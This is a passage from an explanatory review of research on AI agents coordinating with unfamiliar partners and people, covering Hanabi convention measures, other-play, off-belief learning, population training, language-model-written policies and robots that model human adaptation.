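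The drop from 20.99 to 9.15 matters for interpreting cross-play scores. Hu and colleagues use cross-play as a quick first test, which is reasonable because an agent that fails with agents from other runs of the same method is unlikely to do better with a stranger. Passing is much weaker evidence that an agent will work well with people, because agents from separate runs can still share conventions that no person would guess.

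### What people thought of their partners

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the learned other-play agent with SmartBot. Each of 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to like it better.

Scores with SmartBot and the learned agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including trust and teamwork. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team did well.

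With 29 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in score. Scores also rose between the first three games and the last three, probably because people were learning. Experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot's games (r = 0.25) but not in the learned agent's (r = 0.19). These correlations are too similar to be strong evidence that experienced players liked SmartBot because they recognised its conventions. It is safer to conclude that you can't tell from a team's score whether the person could follow what their partner was doing.

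### The convention gap

These scores don't show which conventions an agent uses. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure conventions more directly, by how often a player succeeds with plays that look risky.

Suppose hints have told you that one of your cards is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. You can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3, in your partner's hand or among the discards. If no hint constrains your other cards, you can count the copies that are left:

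| Card | Copies it could still be | Playable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 each | no |
| Blue 2, blue 5 | 1 each | no |
| Blue 3 | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | yes |

That makes eight possibilities, three of them playable, so the play should fail with probability 5/8. This calculation uses only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and doesn't account for why your partner gave those hints.

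The convention gap is the average of these predicted probabilities minus the actual failure rate. Over N plays,

gap = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N − (number of failures)/N.

If you made eight such plays and only one failed, your gap would be 5/8 − 1/8 = 1/2, or 50 percentage points. You would evidently have known something beyond the literal content of the hints.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown them, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A gap of zero doesn't prove that these conditions hold, because an agent that plays only cards it is certain about also has a gap of zero, however informative its partner is.

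A partner who simply likes to point out playable cards will produce a positive gap, even without a convention in Lewis's sense. The measure still shows where players are getting information that the rules alone don't give them.

People's plays fail more often when they read a meaning into an agent's hints that the agent didn't intend. Fukushima and colleagues analysed about 2,000 older games between people and three hand-written agents. Two of the agents chose hints by reasoning about what they wanted the person to do, and the third just gave informative hints. The predicted failure rate of people's plays was about the same with all three, between 38% and 41%. The actual rate was 14% and 18% with the first two agents and 34% with the third.

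The system assigned an agent at random for each game, and the difference also appeared when the same person played with different agents, so player skill alone doesn't explain it. When people played a card straight after a hint from the third agent, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the other two agents. People may have taken the hint as a suggestion to play.

### Where people and agents differ

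A follow-up by Fukushima and Puphal (2026), *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compares people with agents trained in levels by off-belief learning. Level 1 agents learn to read past actions only literally, and agents at each later level can read more into them.

| | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
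| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The human figures come from 425 games on the website hanab.live. People have a larger gap than any of the agents, but they aren't better players. Level 5 scores 24.16 on average with a copy of itself, compared with 18.52 for the people. (The human average counts games lost on the third life as zero. If those teams kept their points, it would be about 20.)

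People and level 5 are much alike in common situations. When a player immediately plays a card that their partner has just pointed out by colour, the gap is +40.9 for people and +40.3 for level 5. Both treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable.

People differ from these agents mainly in using hints that refer to a different card from the one they point at. The best-known example is the finesse, which Bard and colleagues describe in a game with more than two players. Ann tells Carl that he has a 2. Carl will think that it fits on the white stack and play it, but Bob can see that it is the red 2 and that the red stack is still empty. Ann would have no good reason to give this hint unless Bob held the red 1, so Bob infers that he does, presumably as his newest card. He plays that card, which no hint has ever mentioned, and Carl's red 2 then fits, so one hint gets two cards played.

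The hanab.live games have two players, but the same idea applies when your partner hints at one of your cards to signal that you should play another. In 193 cases, people played a card that no hint had touched right after a colour hint to a different card. The literal prediction was that 69.6% of these plays would fail, but 5.7% did. Across all plays that followed a colour hint to another card, the predicted failure rate exceeded the actual rate by 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for level 5. These made up 2.64% of people's plays and 0.28% of level 5's.

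Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents trained this way may be unable to learn such hints, because they interpret each past action as if a fixed earlier policy had produced it. If that policy never used a hint about one card to mean another, the agent has no basis for connecting the hint to the other card. This is only one interpretation of the data, but adding levels doesn't seem to eliminate the difference.

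Levels 2 to 5 work well with one another but not with level 1. When level 5 plays a card straight after a colour hint from a copy of itself, the play fails 0.8% of the time. After a colour hint from level 1, it fails 13.3% of the time, because level 5 still treats the hint as a signal to play and level 1 often doesn't use it that way. Level 1 scores 19.33 with level 5 and 21.09 with a copy of itself, so an agent that reads more into hints can be a worse partner for a more literal one.

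### Blocking a convention

Because level 5 depends heavily on colour hints, Fukushima and Puphal tried removing that convention. They prevented both copies of level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint pointed to it, and made them take their next-best action instead. The average score fell by 2.03 points, from 24.10 to 22.07. But the agents mostly still treated the hint as "play this" and waited a turn to do so. The share of plays using cards from earlier hints rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap on those plays nearly tripled. When the researchers banned the agents from ever playing a card they knew only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the total gap shrank to +3.5.

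They also sorted plays into much finer categories and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap, first separately and then together. Blocking any frequent play lowers the score somewhat, so they compared each result with the effect of blocking random plays equally often. Blocking the top category lowered the score by 0.39 points, but random blocking lowered it by 0.27, and the remaining 0.12 could be noise. The eight separate losses add up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84, presumably because the agents then had fewer ways to convey the same meaning.

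This makes it risky to judge a convention's importance by how often it appears or how large its gap is, because an agent may have a substitute for it. The agents had never trained under these restrictions, though, and might have lost less with retraining. The experiment also can't show how much the finesse matters, because no level uses it often enough for blocking it to make a difference.

Most Hanabi players on hanab.live learned the finesse from others rather than inventing it during a game. Their community publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to new players, so many of them can play with a stranger without agreeing on a plan and already know what a hint to the wrong card means.

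The data fit this. Pairs with at least five games together in the collection have a gap of +26.6 points. Near-strangers, who appear together once and have at most two games each, have a gap of +22.1, with a 95% interval from 17.8 to 26.0. So most of the gap exists before two players have had much chance to learn each other's habits. Casual players who have never seen the manual may well have a smaller gap, and an agent that had mastered the finesse could confuse them as badly as a self-play agent does.

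## How can an agent be trained to work with someone it has never met?

Experienced Hanabi players can work with strangers because they learned the same conventions from other people. An agent has to learn to work with strangers in training, without knowing who its partner will be. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working well with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter, without joint training. In ad hoc teamwork, a closely related problem, the agent joins unfamiliar teammates and adjusts to them during the task.

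In the strict version of zero-shot coordination that Hu and colleagues set out, an agent meets an unfamiliar partner that was trained by the same method to work with strangers. They imagine several firms whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. The firms can't coordinate their cars' policies, but they could all adopt the same training method. People haven't been trained this way, so an agent whose training method solves this problem can still coordinate badly with them.

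### Averaging over symmetries

Suppose two strangers each pick one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they pick the same one of the first nine, and 0.9 if they both pick the tenth. An agent trained by self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself, settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with that copy. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so another training run is equally likely to settle on any of them. Agents from separate runs therefore match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both picked the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both single out because its score is different.

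Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds this lever by averaging over the task's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as any reshuffling of the nine equal levers. Other-play looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. If both players pick the 0.9 lever with probability p, this average is

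0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9,

however they divide their remaining choices among the other nine. It is 0.11 when p = 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.9, when p = 1.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to reorder the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours in its own random order. An agent can't establish a code such as hinting blue to mean "discard your first card", because its partner often sees blue as some other colour.

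Other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the self-play agents to predict whether each card was playable, without other-play, raised it to 17.65, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. So a good part of the improvement had nothing to do with symmetry. In the trial with 20 board game players, the other-play agent had also been trained on the prediction task. It beat the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and lost on three.

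The designer has to supply the list of symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They get competitive scores without the list by training policies at successive levels, each of which responds to the policy one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method but never scored above 2.5 points in cross-play. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time, which seems to explain their higher scores.

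Other-play also doesn't remove conventions that treat all the symmetric options alike. One agent used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Reordering the colours doesn't change that rule, but a person would be unlikely to guess it.

A more basic problem is that people rely on the labels that other-play trains agents to ignore. Most of Schelling's students put the letters in the order ABC, but an agent that treats all six orders as symmetric can only pick one at random. If left and right are listed as symmetric, an other-play agent in a corridor can do no better than choose a side at random, even in a building where everyone keeps right.

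### Reading past actions literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. At each turn, the agent estimates the hidden parts of the game as if everyone had so far followed a fixed base policy, π₀. It then picks the action that will work best if everyone follows the new policy, π₁, from now on. If π₀ acts at random, a hint that a card is green shows only that the card is green, because a random player would have been just as likely to give that hint regardless of what else was in the hand.

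They illustrate this with a game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob can't. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or quits and earns 0.5.

In self-play, the agents learn to use the light as a code and score +10. But "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so agents paired from separate runs score +10 about half the time and −10 the other half.

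Off-belief learning rules out the code. When the light comes on, Bob assumes that Alice acted at random, so he expects a guess to score 0 on average and quits for 0.5 instead. Knowing this, Alice expects 0.5 from turning on the light, 1 from quitting, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. Agents from separate training runs all score 5. If Alice also assumed that Bob's future moves would be random, she would quit, because she would expect him to ignore what he saw once the barrier was gone.

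The new policy chooses action a after history h with probability proportional to

e^(Q(a, h)/T).

Here Q is the expected return under the two assumptions above, and T is a small number that leaves some randomness in the choice. Hu and colleagues prove that for any given π₀ and T there is exactly one such policy. Their proof works backwards from the last turn, where π₀ fixes the agent's beliefs and so the value of each action. Those values determine the last move, which determines the values one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy without anyone having to list symmetries.

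This policy is the level 1 agent from the comparison with human Hanabi players. Using it as the new base gives level 2, and so on. Fukushima and Puphal report a convention gap of only 1.22 points when separately trained level 1 agents play together, so these agents infer almost nothing beyond the literal content of each other's hints, as the theory predicts.

Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with a human proxy trained on records of Hanabi games. The averages were:

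| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (an older network) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 points without any conventions. It does slightly worse than other-play in cross-play but much better with the human proxy, probably because its hints carry only their literal meaning.

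The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. In the corridor both people move at once, so there is no past action to interpret, and the method reduces to self-play and can settle on either side. The designer can avoid this by treating one walker as moving first, but the result may depend on who that is. The method also needs a simulator that can replay a situation with different hidden cards. In practice, higher levels can still diverge between runs, because errors about rare situations build up from level to level. Hu and colleagues also point out that people often introduce new conventions within a single game, which these agents can't do.

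### Practising with many kinds of partner

Population methods train the agent with many different partners instead of restricting what it can learn. In fictitious co-play, the designer trains several agents through self-play and saves copies of each at different stages of training. The late copies have different conventions, and the early ones stand in for less skilled players. A new agent is then trained to maximize its average score with partners drawn from these copies. This works if the eventual partner resembles one of the copies.

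*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a collection of training partners can lack the one an agent needs. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by fictitious co-play with 30 saved partners scored 987 in self-play but only 236 in cross-play.

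Other methods deliberately make the partners differ. CoMeDi, by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, trains each new policy to do well with itself and badly with the earlier ones. A policy could do this by sabotaging any partner it doesn't recognise, so CoMeDi also trains it to play well from situations that mixed teams have reached.

More varied partners don't guarantee a better agent. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measures how differently the partners in each collection act in the same situation. The paper's own method did best with people, even though its partners scored only 0.30 on average, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.43 for CoMeDi.

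That method varies the kitchens as well as the partners. It first trains partners by self-play in thousands of computer-generated Overcooked kitchens, then trains a new agent with saved copies of those partners, again in many kitchens. The agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

In the human trial, 73 participants each played with six agents in random order, in two kitchens called Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than each of the others, although it had never trained in these kitchens and four of the other five had. Participants also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

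The fifth rival had also trained in many kitchens, but only with copies of itself, so the variety of kitchens can't explain the whole advantage. The trial doesn't show how much of the rest came from the training partners and how much from the prediction exercise, because participants didn't play with a version that lacked only one of them.

Kang and colleagues get varied partners without changing the kitchen. While training a partner, they pick a situation s* and penalize the partner for coming close to it. Its reward becomes

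r − α/(distance to s* + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If s* lies on the usual route to the pot, the partner learns another route. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would just produce a useless partner. So the method estimates how much each block lowers the partner's expected score, and over the course of training it uses the costly blocks less and less often. The final agent trains on the ordinary reward, with a mixture of these partners and copies of itself. In the task with four goals, it scored 957 in cross-play.

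Forty people then tried seven agents in all five of the original kitchens, for a total of 35 one-minute games each. The state-blocking agent had the highest scores in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for how smoothly the pair worked together. Kang and colleagues give the average number of deliveries per game for six of the agents:

| Training method | Deliveries per game with a person |
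|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.2 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.4 |
| GAMMA (partners sampled from a model of partner behaviour) | 1.4 |
| MEP (a collection rewarded for variety) | 2.1 |
| E3T (copies of the agent that sometimes act at random) | 2.6 |
| State blocking | 2.9 |

State blocking also uses E3T's random actions and partner-prediction training, so the modest difference between 2.6 and 2.9 deliveries is the best estimate of what blocking itself adds. Kang and colleagues also tuned the penalty separately for each kitchen. The collision measure is less informative than it sounds because it divides collisions by deliveries. A pair that collided just as often but made 2.9 deliveries instead of 1.2 would more than halve its collisions per delivery.

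### Staying close to human play

If there are enough records of human play, an agent can learn to play well without straying far from what people do. Suppose people in some situation choose action a with probability τ(a), and a is worth Q(a) to the agent. Human-regularised training rewards the agent for value but charges it for departing from τ. The usual charge is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best policy is then proportional to

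τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ).

In a corridor where people keep right 90% of the time, keeping right is worth 0.9 and keeping left is worth 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the odds of keeping right are 9 × e^1.6, or about 45 to 1, so the agent keeps right 98% of the time. If two actions are equally good, the exponential terms cancel and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do. An agent trained by self-play would settle on one of them by chance.

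Researchers at Meta used this approach, under the name piKL, in the board game Diplomacy. In the version without messages, moves are the only way players can show that they want to cooperate, so an agent has to make moves that people will understand. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used human data in a similar way to train simulated drivers that are compatible with human drivers.

The result depends on whose records the designer uses and on the value of λ. If λ is too large, the agent copies people's mistakes, and if it is too small, the agent drifts back towards private conventions.

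### Asking a language model to write the policy

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, by Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (November 2026), a general-purpose language model instead writes the agent's policy as an ordinary computer program. The model has two hours in a standard coding tool that lets it edit files and run code. It gets the rules of the game and a template, but no example strategies, internet access or view of the simulator's source code. The last program it chose then plays the game without further help from the model.

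The model is instructed to write a program that maximizes the score with partner programs written independently in other runs. It can test its program only in self-play, so it has to judge which version would be easiest for an unfamiliar program to work with. Each run starts afresh with differently worded instructions.

In one logged run, Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, was writing a policy for a kitchen in which one cook has to signal the recipe to the other. It wrote several alternative partners and found that some couldn't read the policy's two-marker signal. It changed the policy to try a different signal whenever the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in, then checked that partners working at half speed wouldn't trigger the switch by accident. The policy scored 180 in self-play both after the first change and after a later revision, so the self-play score alone gave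 no reason to prefer either version.

The kitchen belongs to Overcooked V2, a harder version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the room and the recipe changes at random. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one costs 20. In the "demonstration" kitchens, one cook can show the other what to make by starting the dish. In the "grounded" ones, a button reveals the recipe for 5 points. In the "test-time" ones, the cooks have to work out a signal as they go. These are the average cross-play scores:

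| Kitchen | Self-play | Other-play | Fictitious co-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

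The older agents could usually cook, and those trained by self-play scored between 145 and 195 with copies of themselves. But with partners from other runs, the self-play agents delivered so many wrong dishes that their average score was often negative. The language models' programs scored nearly as well with new partners. In the simple grounded kitchen, GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, scored 138 with itself and 137 with partners from other runs.

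The results are similar in Yokai, a game in which players privately look at face-down cards, move them and leave hints to bring cards of the same colour together. In the easiest version, with nine cards and perfect memory, other-play scored 4.8 in cross-play and level 4 of off-belief learning scored 2.8, while Astra's programs scored 7.3. When the players' memory was imperfect, other-play learned almost nothing. Fable's programs averaged 6.9 and Astra's 6.5, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in 25 games.

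### Conventions written in plain language

The programs are weaker in Hanabi, where older methods already coordinate well between runs. But Chirra and colleagues also tested whether language models could write Hanabi programs that follow a given set of written conventions, an option the older methods don't offer. They gave the models the first level of the H-Group conventions, the system that players on hanab.live teach.

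They tested the results with two kinds of partner. One was a pair of bots, known as the AH2AC2 bots, trained on records of human games. The other was a bot that the Hanabi community wrote by hand to follow the H-Group conventions.

| Policy | With itself | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
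| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable, without the text | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable, with the text | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, using Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Reading the text raised Fable's score with the H-Group bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. It didn't reliably help with the bots trained on human games. Fable's score with them fell, while Astra's rose from 17.02 to 17.87. Those bots presumably learned from many people who don't follow the H-Group system closely.

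The hybrid in the last row trains a neural network by self-play but adds a penalty whenever it is unlikely to do what the written program would have done:

loss = self-play loss − 0.2 · E[log π(a*, h)],

where a* is the program's action after history h and π(a*, h) is the probability that the network takes it. This is a close relative of human-regularised training, with a program written from a manual in place of records of human play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that code is a poor way to keep track of everything a long game has revealed, which a network can learn to do over billions of moves.

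The agent in the first row was trained with the same learning method but without the penalty, so the comparison is fair. Adding the penalty lowered the score between runs only slightly, from 24.43 to 24.14, and raised the score with the H-Group bot from 4.41 to 21.97. The hybrid also scores higher with that bot than the bot does with itself.

Astra's programs also learned the finesse, a hint at one card that gets another card played, from a few pages of instructions. Off-belief agents had hardly ever used such hints. In three-player games, Astra's programs without the instructions almost never attempted a finesse and never completed one. With the instructions, they attempted it in 43% of the situations that allowed it and completed it in 32%. The hybrid completed it in 45%, nearly as often as the H-Group bot, which did so in 48%.

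### Were new algorithms needed?

Many researchers had expected that progress on Overcooked V2 would require new training algorithms. Language models didn't look like an alternative, because policies from older models such as GPT-5.2 had coordinated poorly even in simple tasks in an earlier 2026 study that Chirra co-wrote. The models in that study had to write a program in a single step and couldn't run it.

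Chirra and colleagues repeated that single-step test with newer models. Astra beat the strongest older method in nine of ten environments without running anything, so most of the reversal comes from better models. Running and revising the program helped further, improving on the first version in all 30 comparisons and on the single-step version in 25. Weaker models still fail. In the wide test-time kitchen, programs by GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 4 across runs, while Fable's scored 218.

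More capable models don't necessarily write programs that work better with strangers. When Chirra and colleagues asked models for the highest self-play score rather than telling them to prepare for strangers, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at inventing private conventions when those helped. The instruction to prepare for strangers therefore matters, as does the model's ability.

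The models might have read about these kitchens during training. Fable could name all six, but Astra couldn't name any, and none of the models that Chirra and colleagues asked could draw one exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, for which the models couldn't have memorised solutions. In one, agents trained by self-play scored 90 when paired with themselves and 31 when paired across training runs, while Astra's programs scored 74 and 66 respectively.

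Shared background knowledge could still explain much of this coordination. Six runs of one model start from the same network, which has already learned a lot about how people cook, point and take turns. Two runs may pick the same signal because that background makes it the obvious choice, much as Schelling's students picked Grand Central. Programs written by different companies' models also work well together, but those models probably learned from much of the same text. This background may help with human partners, who share much of it. But it also makes agreement between such runs weaker evidence of good general reasoning about strangers than agreement between networks trained from scratch.

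Chirra and colleagues didn't test any of this with live people. All the partners were programs, including the two bots trained on human games, and the human score in Yokai comes from people playing with each other. The researchers warn against reading the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

### Why compatible training runs aren't enough

Chirra and colleagues call good cross-play between runs a necessary but not sufficient condition for working with strangers. Agents that clash with agents from other runs of the same method are unlikely to work well with a stranger, but agents that agree across runs may share a convention that people don't have. If the agents from every run keep left in the corridor, cross-play is perfect, yet each of them blocks a person who keeps right. Something close to this happens in Hanabi, where agents trained by self-play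 with extra randomness score 24.43 points with agents from other runs but 4.41 with a partner that follows a human convention.

The trial by Kang and colleagues shows the same thing with live partners. Averaged over the five kitchens, fictitious co-play scored 224 in cross-play and E3T scored 126. The order reversed with people. Human-agent pairs made 1.4 deliveries a game with fictitious co-play and 2.6 with E3T.

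E3T's result also suggests that "necessary" holds only as a rule of thumb. For example, two agents that always wait for their partner to choose a side before they move would each get past a person who walks straight ahead, but if they met each other, they would both stand still.

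## How do an agent and a person adapt to each other over repeated rounds?

An agent that meets the same partner many times can use earlier meetings to do better in later ones. To do this, it needs a partner model, which is an estimate of how the partner will act, including in response to the agent. This is easiest when the partner never changes.

### Working out who the partner is

Suppose a robot passes the same colleague in a corridor every morning. The robot considers two types of person. Right-keepers keep right 90% of the time, and left-keepers keep right 10% of the time. If 80% of the people in the building are right-keepers, the colleague will keep right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the robot keeps right. But the colleague keeps left, and they block each other.

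The robot now updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each type by how likely that type was to do what the colleague just did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| | Before | Chance of keeping left | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-keeper | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Left-keeper | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The chance that the colleague keeps right next time is now 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 0.35, so the robot keeps left on the second morning. The colleague keeps left again and they pass. The robot updates a second time, getting 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031 for the right-keeper and 0.69 × 0.9 = 0.62 for the left-keeper, which rescale to 0.05 and 0.95. If the colleague keeps right on the third morning, the probability that the colleague is a right-keeper goes back up to 0.31, but the robot should still keep left.

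This only works if the colleague resembles one of the types on the robot's list. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to get the list from data. In pilot studies, people followed only a few dominant strategies, even though the steps of the task could be done in a very large number of orders. The researchers therefore grouped recorded demonstrations into types. Their robot worked out a new person's type during the task, sometimes choosing an action because the person's response would be informative. Participants thought the robot anticipated their actions.

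Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, did something similar in Overcooked. They sorted recordings of human pairs into strategies, such as dividing the work into roles or each doing whatever comes next, and trained one policy for each. The resulting agent, called MESH, lets these policies vote on every move. A policy's vote depends on how badly it has predicted the person so far, with recent moves counting for more. If there are K strategies, the weight of strategy k is

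w_k = (1 − share_k)/(K − 1),

where share_k is that strategy's share of the total prediction error. This is more cautious than Bayes' rule. With three strategies, no weight can exceed one half, even for a strategy that has predicted every move correctly.

In an online study, 125 people played all five of the original kitchens with MESH and with an agent trained on a single model of human play. Pairs with MESH served significantly more orders in Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, and about the same number in the other three kitchens. MESH spent less time idle in every kitchen, but people preferred the other agent in Coordination Ring. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their separately trained policies often ended up behaving alike, and the cautious weights would also have blurred the differences between them. In their simulations, two players with the same strategy sometimes did worse than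 two with different ones, so an agent shouldn't copy its partner's strategy just because it recognises it.

### Separating the task from the partner

A basketball player who joins a new team already knows how to dribble, and only has to learn the team's signals. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, build this division into the agent. One part of its network, the task module, is shared across all partners. Each partner also gets a module of their own. The agent's probability of taking action a with partner i in situation s is proportional to the product of the two modules' outputs:

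π_i(a | s) ∝ g_task(a | s) · g_i(a | s).

Without further constraints, either module could learn everything, so training penalizes the agent when the task module's output differs from the average of the agent's policies across all its partners.

Their running example is a game in which two players each pick one of four levers and score a point if they both pick the same good one. In situation A, only lever 1 is good. In situation B, levers 2 and 4 are both good. If half of the training partners use lever 2 in situation B and half use lever 4, the task module should learn these probabilities:

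| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 | Lever 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Situation B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When a new partner arrives, the agent's module for them does not yet favour any lever. The agent still plays lever 1 immediately in situation A. In situation B it tries only levers 2 and 4, without having to relearn that lever 3 is useless. If the partner keeps using lever 2, the new module soon leads the agent to favour it too.

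The same division should help when the task changes and the partner stays, if partners carry their conventions over. Shih and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of people, who sat in separate rooms and saw each other's choice only after each try. Each pair had five tries at three situations, then moved on to three new ones. One new situation had the same two good levers as an earlier one, and another had a different pair. On their first try, people matched much more often where the good levers were familiar.

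The pairs seem to have carried over a convention. The familiar levers might have been easier to agree on, but when people first tried them in the first task, they did worse than in the situation with only one good lever. General practice with the game can't explain the whole difference, because it should have helped equally with the unfamiliar levers. The study didn't include an AI partner, but the researchers later used its data to build simulated partners, and their agent adapted to those faster than the alternatives did.

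The model assumes that a partner's choice in one situation is independent of their choices in others. People are often more consistent than that. Somebody who picks the leftmost good lever in one situation will probably pick the leftmost good one in others, but this agent would have to learn that preference separately in each situation.

### When the person adapts too

The robot in the corridor treated its colleague's behavior as fixed. If the colleague learns about the robot in the same way, both may switch sides after the first collision and block each other again.

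Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, give the robot a model of how people adapt. A person and a robot carry a table through a door, and have to turn it one way or the other to fit. The robot's way is better because its sensor then faces the door, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer the other way. If they push in different directions, the table doesn't move. After each disagreement, the person switches to the robot's way with probability α and otherwise insists on their own. The robot has to estimate α, which represents the person's willingness to adapt.

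The researchers allow five values of α and start by treating them as equally likely. Someone with willingness α insists with probability 1 − α, so Bayes' rule gives the following, leaving aside a small allowance for random behaviour:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Chance of switching next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
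| Insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |

The robot starts by deliberately trying to steer the person toward its own approach. If the person switches, the robot carries on. If they keep insisting on theirs, the chance of a switch soon becomes too small to justify further delay, and the robot gives in.

In an online experiment, 69 people who all initially preferred the worse way of turning the table clicked buttons and watched videos of it. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% after cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn what the person wants. The methods themselves partly explain this difference, since a robot that learns your preference gives you little reason to change it. Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that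 never switched to the person's way (p = 0.048), but they weren't significantly more satisfied with the collaboration.

The model assumes that people respond only to the last few steps, and the number of steps matters. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that they remembered just one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched to each other's way at the same moment, and then the person switched back. Because the robot had just been using the person's original way, it interpreted the switch back as the person following it, and wrongly concluded that the person was easy to lead. With a memory of three steps, the robot could detect that the person had returned to their first choice.

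Two follow-up studies tested how stable a person's willingness to adapt is. In one, 43 people carried the table repeatedly. The researchers expected people who had resisted to trust the robot more and then become more willing to follow it, but the data didn't support this. In the other, 58 people also crossed a hallway with the robot, and those who had refused to adapt with the table were less likely to adapt in the hallway. So α seems to be partly a trait of the person, and a robot could reuse its estimate of α when it does a different task with the same person.

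### Practising with partners that adapt

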